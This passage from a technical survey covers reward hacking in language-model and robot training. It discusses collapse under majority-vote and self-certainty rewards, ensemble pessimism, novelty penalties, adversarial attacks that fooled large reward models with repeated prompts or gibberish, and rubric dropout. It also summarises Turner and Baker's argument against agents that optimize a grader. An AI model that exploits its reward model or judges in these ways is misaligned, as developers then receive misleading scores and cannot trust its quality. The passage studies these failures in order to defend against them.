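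In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as accuracy collapsed, models trained on their own votes gave fewer different answers, until they gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. In one majority-vote run described by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. A model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward because it always agrees with itself. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward provides no signal to reverse the change.

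Rewarding a model for certainty can reduce its accuracy to zero. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 7,500 problems from the standard MATH dataset, with self-certainty as the only reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. They also report a fall to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The decline was smaller in another comparison in the same paper, where accuracy under self-certainty fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

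In one example, the model has to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284 itself), then do the same for the result. Before the collapse, the model correctly answered 284. Afterward, it repeatedly checked its list of divisors but left out 142, even though it had just calculated 284 / 2 = 142. The wrong answer had a self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the earlier correct one.

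#### How one reward can help and then harm

Lu and colleagues also constructed a simple case in which accuracy must rise and then fall. A model chooses among a low-confidence wrong approach, a correct one, and a very high-confidence wrong one, which earn certainty rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Training multiplies each approach's probability by e^(θ · reward), where θ grows over time, and rescales the results to sum to one.

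| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Correct | Confident and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

At first, training on this reward mostly replaces the common, low-confidence error with the correct approach. The high-confidence error is initially too rare to have much effect, but it earns the highest reward and eventually replaces the correct approach. An engineer who checked only the early part of the run would conclude that certainty was a good reward.

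#### Computer programs

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in programming. They tried four certainty rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 problems, and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. With token entropy as the reward, accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% that training with real test cases reached after 100 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had dropped to 9.3% by step 200.

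Under all four rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, whereas training with real test cases shortened them to about 5,300. He and colleagues had suggested that averaging over the length of an answer would probably prevent very short ones. All four rewards are averages, so averaging wasn't enough here. The model's certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

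The damage was also harder to repair after longer training on self-certainty. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to real test cases at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as without any self-certainty training. When they switched at step 105, accuracy was only 12.0% after another 40 steps.

### When the signal helps

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for majority vote. A training step adds up the gradients from many problems, and in their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless other labels are wrong in a similar way.

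The effect depends on how closely the gradients' directions align. If 256 gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 16. On problems where the majority was right, gradients from true labels aligned slightly, with an average cosine of 0.022 between pairs, which would give a sum of length about 41. The errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards, so they mostly canceled out. The first update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

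Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the update essentially unchanged. When the researchers instead chose which 20% to reverse by answer length, the update's cosine with the correct direction fell to 0.29, and when they reversed 31% this way, it was negative. Scattered and shared verifier errors differ in the same way.

The researchers compared the training updates on five models, but ran full training on only one, Qwen3-4B-Base, and analyzed only the first 20 steps. In those steps, training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard math test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than random errors would, so cancellation within one step doesn't guarantee a good result after hundreds of steps.

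#### Starting knowledge and small datasets

Majority-vote and self-certainty rewards both work best if the model's confidence already tracks correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on math, science and graph puzzles. Majority vote led to lasting gains only on math and science, and only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty failed in every setting.

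Lu, Ye and their colleagues report gains from majority vote for Llama, but they used labeled validation problems to choose the best checkpoint. Someone without any labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

Llama learned from its own majority votes after Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked reasoning for 43,500 math problems. Training it on the final solutions to the same problems wasn't enough. Additional training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the worked reasoning but couldn't replace it.

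Majority-vote training can be more stable with less data. He and colleagues found that it remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that with small sets, the model memorizes a few answers without changing much else. Accuracy on other competition problems improved even when the majority answers to almost all of 32 training problems were wrong. Stability on small sets makes the method more suitable for test-time training, in which a model adapts to the unlabeled questions it has to answer. When Jin and colleagues tried this on 279 programming problems, it delayed the decline in accuracy but didn't prevent it.

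#### Learning from selected answers

Selective variants use the model's certainty more cautiously. Lu and colleagues sort the tokens of each answer by self-certainty and compare answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer beats another if the model is more certain of it on at least eight levels, and it is rewarded if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Answers under 550 tokens don't count. The table gives average accuracy on 12 math and science tests.

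| Training signal | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Average self-certainty (best checkpoint) | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote (best checkpoint) | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Selective self-certainty (final checkpoint) | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True labels (best checkpoint) | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The selective method did better than average self-certainty on all three models, even without choosing a checkpoint, though majority vote was still better for Llama. On the Qwen models, the selective method also did better than true labels, which is surprising and may depend on this training setup of only one pass through the data. When the researchers discarded 40% of the answers at random, accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%, so using fewer answers doesn't by itself explain the improvement over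 average self-certainty.

Ye and colleagues reward each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, but they don't update the model on the final answer's tokens, so it can't increase its reward simply by making one answer more likely on every problem. On nine tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.2% with this method, compared with 32.6% for ordinary majority vote at its best checkpoint and 35.6% for training on true labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which obtaining real labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random.

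### Unfamiliar inputs or training alone

In the pseudo-label example, the classifier fails on the airplane because the input is unfamiliar. It was overconfident about the airplane before self-training began, and a good novelty detector could have removed the airplane from the data. In the two-answer example, by contrast, the model may have seen many similar questions, and the model's initial error becomes permanent only because training rewards agreement.

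He et al. isolated this second effect by training a model on one math problem at a time, for 100 rounds each, so the training introduced no new kinds of question. In 22 of 25 cases, training simply made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Very short or repetitive answers can also arise on familiar problems, since the formula rewards them directly.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows both effects in one experiment, in which a chart-reading model trained on its own majority answers to 250 bar, line and scatter charts. When the researchers combined its answers across redrawn versions of each chart, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on these types and by 10.4 to 27.2 on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which weren't in the training set. Unfamiliar chart types can't explain the decline on the trained types. The larger decline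 on the new types suggests that unfamiliarity made the problem worse, though those charts may also be harder. With a single version of each chart, accuracy fell in all five runs on the new types but in only three on the trained types.

Freezing the scorer can introduce unfamiliar inputs into a process that otherwise has none. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which a frozen copy of a model scored the answers of the version in training. The version in training was exploiting the frozen copy's self-certainty by about step 100, while a scorer that was updated along with it kept working for 150 steps. Like a frozen reward model, the frozen copy has to score answers that look less and less like its own. But self-certainty also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere when the scorer kept changing, so updating the scorer delays the failure without removing its cause.

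## Ways to make a learned reward safer to optimize

A learned reward causes trouble when a bad output gets a high score, and most defenses rely on something that might set such an output apart from a good one. Several reward models may disagree about it, it may look unusual, developers may be able to find it in advance, or a person may still recognize it as bad. A search can get around a defense by finding an output for which its assumption fails. (The KL penalty relies on none of these, because it limits how far the policy moves whatever the errors are.)

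### Pessimism with several reward models

Pessimism means scoring an answer by a low estimate of its reward where the reward model is unsure. A standard reward model returns one number and no measure of doubt, so researchers train an ensemble of K reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. There are three common rules for combining their scores r_1 to r_K:

- mean: μ = (1/K) Σ_i r_i
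- worst case: the smallest r_i
- mean minus variance: μ − λσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the K scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three models each give answer A a score of 5, but give answer B scores of 4, 7 and 7.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | B |
| Worst case | 5 | 4 | A |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | 5 | 5.7 | B |
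| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | A |

The right rule depends on why one model gave B a 4. It may have detected a factual error that the other two missed, or it may just score an unfamiliar format inaccurately.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores, p, with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β for every unit of KL divergence between them. After the opponent's best move, the answer's reward is

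min_Q { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). For answer B, the exact formula and this normal approximation give:

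| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.79 | 5.70 |
| 2 | 5.46 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.55 | 3.00 |

With β = 0.5, the approximation puts B below the lowest score any of the three models gave it. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the variance itself. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, still recommend the approximation as a default because the rest of the distribution's shape is even harder to estimate from a small ensemble.

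A Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward leads to β · log E_p[e^(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain answers. Pessimism is therefore a precaution the designer chooses, since accounting for uncertainty doesn't automatically produce it.

#### Errors that all the models share

The three rules come from experiments by Coste and colleagues in 2023, in which the pessimistic rules reduced exploitation of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but noted that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's group also found that the worst-case rule could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Later work confirmed that ensembles slow exploitation but don't prevent it.

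The reason is that disagreement measures only part of the error. Suppose model i's error is s + e_i, where s is common to all the models and e_i is its own. The error of the ensemble's mean then has variance

Var(s) + Var(e)/K

Averaging more reward models shrinks their individual errors but not the error they share. If the true reward, the shared error and each individual error are independent and normal with variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true reward of 1.45 with one reward model, 1.64 with three and 1.77 with infinitely many. A perfect reward model would achieve 2.51.

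Pessimistic scoring doesn't correct errors that all the models in an ensemble share. If three models all give a bad answer a 9, the variance is zero and every rule for combining the scores returns 9. Optimizing a pessimistic score can even make shared errors a larger fraction of the remaining errors, because it penalizes individual models' errors but not shared ones. A search can find shared errors, as it did when it produced images that fooled the averaged output of three networks.

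### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Running several large reward models throughout training takes a lot of compute, so some recent methods estimate uncertainty with a single model. One option is to put a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, as Kristiadi and colleagues did for classifiers. This gives every answer a mean reward and a variance with little extra compute.

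In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards as quantiles, such as the values that the reward should fall below 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. For the quantile at level τ, the training penalty is τ for every unit by which the prediction is too low and 1 − τ for every unit by which it is too high. The penalty per unit on the 90% quantile is therefore nine times as large when the prediction is too low, which pushes it up to the value that the reward should fall below 90% of the time. They use the middle quantile as the reward.

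A second step calibrates the uncertainty on held-out examples. If the quantiles form ten intervals, each should contain the reward about 10% of the time. For each held-out example, the method counts how many adjacent intervals are needed to cover the observed reward, then picks a number that is enough for, say, 90% of the examples. If that number is eight, the prediction for a new answer is the narrowest run of eight intervals, and a wide run indicates an unreliable score.

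Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer gets a reward of 8.0, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20.0. The group's mean is 9.0, so after standardization the helpful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Training would make the helpful answer less likely because the long one's score is too high. Their method treats the width of the interval as measurement noise and gives answers with noisier rewards less weight in the update. On three preference datasets, they report better calibration and less exploitation than with standard training.

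The calibration step guarantees that the interval contains the true reward at least 90% of the time, on average. This guarantee assumes that the new answer is exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. Answers from a policy trained on the reward don't meet this condition, and they move further from it as training continues. A search could also find a bad answer with a high middle quantile and a narrow interval, much as a search can find images that pass a novelty detector.

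Better labels could improve the estimates for ordinary answers. An annotator who slightly prefers one answer usually produces the same training label as one who is nearly certain, so Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how strong each preference is.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use novelty as the reason for doubt. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for ordinary answers. The predictions should be worse for answers unlike those in its training data, so the method subtracts the squared prediction error from the reward:

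score(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here T(x, y) is the vector of features the reward model computes for prompt x and answer y, and P(x, y) is the small network's prediction of it. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this kind of prediction error as a bonus for exploring new states. Yu and colleagues reverse its sign to make it a penalty, which they call caution.

They tested it with best-of-n selection on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network was trained only on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The table gives the highest accuracy across all tested values of n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

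| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder math) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so using its scores made results worse. Someone without correct answers to check against wouldn't know how much weight to give the reward model.

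Some of the gain may come from the penalty enforcing the required answer format, since typical answers follow it. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required marker before the final number, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first.

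Larger versions of the small network predicted the features with about half the error but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues think these versions had also become good at predicting the features of unusual answers, which removes the prediction error used to identify them. Predicting the features of a random network, as is common in exploration, worked much worse than predicting the reward model's own. With the best penalty strength for each, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% for the reward model's features and 74.9% for the random network's.

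#### Good answers that look unusual

One objection to pessimism is that some of the best answers are also unusual. Yu and colleagues raise it against an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the model's ordinary distribution. They call the method overly conservative because it treats all departures from that distribution alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

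The prediction-error penalty applies to each answer separately, but it measures unfamiliarity, not correctness. Suppose a typical answer has a reward of 1.0 and a prediction error of 0.2, while an original, correct solution has a reward of 2.0 and a prediction error of 1.5. With λ = 1, their scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the typical answer wins. Lowering λ to 0.5 would reverse this, but it would also let through more bad answers that are equally unusual. This problem is probably small for grade-school math, where a familiar method usually works, and larger for research or creative writing.

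These tests also involve a fairly weak search. Choosing among 512 answers from a fixed model corresponds to a KL divergence of at most about 5.2, and no policy was trained against the penalized score. A trained policy could learn to produce bad answers with familiar features, which receive only a small penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards, but the proof also concerns selection from a fixed distribution.

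### Retraining on discovered failures

Developers can also run the search themselves and correct what it finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker's reward uses the target's score R₁ and the score R₂ of a second reward model:

- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt
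- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise

The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model scores well and the second model scores very badly. A filter keeps only the answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual. Each remaining answer is paired with an ordinary answer that has an above-average score, and the ordinary answer is automatically labeled as the better one. The researchers add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

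They also attacked three leading reward models without retraining them. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher but human judges preferred the ordinary one. The judges compared 50 pairs of answers for each model.

| Reward model | Successful attacks | Example of what it scored too highly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
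| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | Text without punctuation |

Optimizing a policy against these reward models for three times the usual number of steps produced such failures in only 18% to 24% of pairs, so long training is a poor way to find out how bad a reward model's errors can be.

#### What retraining achieved

With a reward model retrained this way, a policy could train for three times as many steps before exploitation appeared, though in the more detailed results on real preference data the gain was two to three times. In a setting with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer. The score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of this improvement.

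Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between reward models tracks quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on adversarial ones (−0.70). They conclude that subtracting disagreement from every reward mostly adds noise, and that disagreement is better used to find failures. The correlation on adversarial answers may be partly due to how those answers were selected, because the attacker looks for answers that the second reward model scores badly, and that model is a reasonable judge of quality.

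The method can't find errors that both models share, for the same reason that an ensemble can't. It takes about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another.

The attack's failure after two rounds also shows only that this particular search no longer works. Image classifiers retrained on one kind of fooling image could still be fooled by another, and Yu and colleagues argue that listing every way to exploit a reward is impractical. Retraining is still useful because it removes the errors that are easiest to find, which are probably the first a policy would exploit.

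### Stricter acceptance thresholds

If a reward model only accepts or rejects attempts, its user can require more confidence before accepting one. The reason to do so is the finding that false positives usually do more damage than false negatives. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such a threshold to train a robot on videos of attempts generated by a world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each action. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot's policy learns to imitate the accepted ones.

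When the judge answered only yes or no, it accepted 23 of 40 human-labeled attempts, and eight of the 23 were failures. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge's probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate on five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for imitating only its real successes. The researchers didn't train a policy without the threshold, so the threshold's contribution to this gain is unknown.

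With a yes-or-no reward, a policy also gets no extra reward for raising its score further above the threshold. But a higher threshold only helps if false positives tend to score lower than real successes. In the cube arrangement where Robometer scored the decoy above the target, a stricter threshold would probably have rejected more successes than failures. No threshold would have rejected the optimized gibberish while accepting good answers, because the gibberish scored far higher.

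### Changing the criteria during training

For open-ended questions, developers often replace a single reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. If s_k is 1 when an answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = Σ_k w_k s_k / Σ_k w_k

Many rubrics include generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy may satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening with a tidy list, whatever the answer contains.

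Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and the next step draws a new selection. On average this only scales down each answer's lead over its group, and standardization cancels the scaling. What changes is how steady the lead is. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the variance of the lead is

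f(1 − f) · Σ_k w_k² δ_k²

where δ_k is the answer's lead on criterion k. Suppose two answers are each ahead by a total of 1, with all weights equal to 1. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second is ahead by 0.1 on each of ten. With f = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion thus earns nothing on half the steps, while a broadly better answer almost always earns something. The researchers offer this as intuition for why the method helps, since they haven't established the mechanism.

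The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical and science questions, with a cheap language model as the training judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that costs 20 times as much both graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The training judge's grades are the proxy score, and the stronger judge's grades stand in for the true score. The last two columns of the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

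| Test questions | Criteria dropped | Highest true score | Later true score | Later proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 68.5% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 67.9% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 68.5% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 87.6% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 86.7% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 86.9% |

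The proxy scores were almost identical with and without dropout, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell which policy was better. Dropout reduced the decline in the true score but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the true score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, the policy trained without dropout produced answers that were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

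Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results on medical questions than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover everything that matters. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, and this may be because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Similar criteria can undo the effect of random dropping. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this version kept the true score higher in both subjects and at all three model sizes tested.

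The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the training judge's score rose. Rubric dropout changes which criteria count but doesn't change the training judge, so it offers little protection against an answer that misleads that judge on most criteria at once.

### Fresh labels on what the policy produces

Each of these methods still scores new behavior with a reward learned from old judgments. Collecting labels on the new behavior addresses the change in distribution directly, as label queries did for robots and continued feedback did for the Atari agents.

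In Guo and colleagues' robot study, a world model trained on expert demonstrations predicted success too often. Of 20 clips in which the robot had failed, it predicted success in 11. Training it on the policy's own attempts as well, including the failures, reduced this to one, while the number of real successes it predicted correctly fell only from 28 to 26 out of 30. Each round required 50 real attempts per task, each labeled as a success or failure.

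Fresh labels help only if the person or system providing them can recognize the failure. This is easy when a block hasn't been stacked and harder when a medical answer is subtly wrong. The labels also arrive after the policy has acted, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not if a single exploit could do serious harm.

### Robust judges or different learners

A judge needs to be more robust when the learner is more likely to exploit it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies the system's training signal. The risk is lower for a helper such as an interpretability tool if the system's training goal is largely independent of the tool's output. The risk also depends on the system's abilities and computing resources, so a judge that is robust against the current policy may fail against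 a stronger one.

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to try to build a grader that withstands any search. Their post, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, describes an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them, for instance by how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor's main goal is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The more plans it compares, the more strongly it selects for plans the grader overrates. This is the optimizer's curse, which also affects best-of-n sampling.

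One repair Turner and Baker consider is to trust high estimates less when uncertainty is large, but a wide search would also find the places where the uncertainty estimates are wrong. This objection also applies to pessimistic rewards. Another repair is to improve the grader as the actor improves, on the theory that judging plans is easier than inventing them. They reply that this advantage disappears if the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. They also point out that the problem arises even for simple goals such as planting flowers, which suggests that it comes from having an actor optimize a grader's evaluations, not from the complexity of human values.

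Their alternative is an agent that cares about the goal itself. They compare a child who wants his mother to judge that he works hard with one who wants to work hard. As the first child gets smarter, he finds more ways to earn her approval without working, while the second has no reason to look for them. In a follow-up, Turner argues that the second child's values don't have to be flawless, because he isn't searching for whatever triggers them most strongly. An agent that wants diamonds might consider a handful of plans and would avoid any that only tricked it into expecting diamonds, because those plans would produce fewer diamonds. It could still choose such a plan by mistake.

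#### Replies to Turner and Baker

Commenters on the post questioned whether this avoids the problem. One argued that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful to give up, in which case researchers will have to make it safe. Another thought agents that search harder would outcompete those that don't. Turner answered that considering every possible plan wastes effort, because the agent then has to defend its own judgment against the worst of them. He didn't object to planning itself, and acknowledged that he had no way to get all the benefits of search without the risks.

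A commenter also argued that people consider few plans and still fall for scams, cults and bad ideologies, some of which they invent themselves. Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than he had thought, but noted that other people are often deliberately manipulating the victims. The same commenter said that charitable funders face applicants who want a high evaluation, and that nobody considers it hopeless for funders to respond by strengthening their evaluations. Turner agreed that this makes sense when such applicants already exist, but said that nobody should create that situation on purpose.

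Another option is to choose plans with probabilities given by a softmax of their estimated values, so that small errors in the estimates matter less. However, softmax still picks the top plan almost every time if its estimated value is far above the rest. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same weakness.

Part of the disagreement is about what the argument covers. Turner and Baker criticize agents that pursue a grade, but they explicitly allow using a grader in training to give an agent the right values. However, training is also a search for behavior that scores well. The robot policies that learned to open the wrong drawer didn't need to aim for a high score from Robometer, because training made their high-scoring attempts more common. Training an agent with its own values would therefore still require a reward that correctly scores the behavior that occurs in training. This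 is a weaker requirement than correctly scoring every possible plan, but learned rewards often fail to meet it. If a judge accepts pictures of diamonds as diamonds, training could produce an agent that values the pictures and keeps making them without trying to fool a grader.
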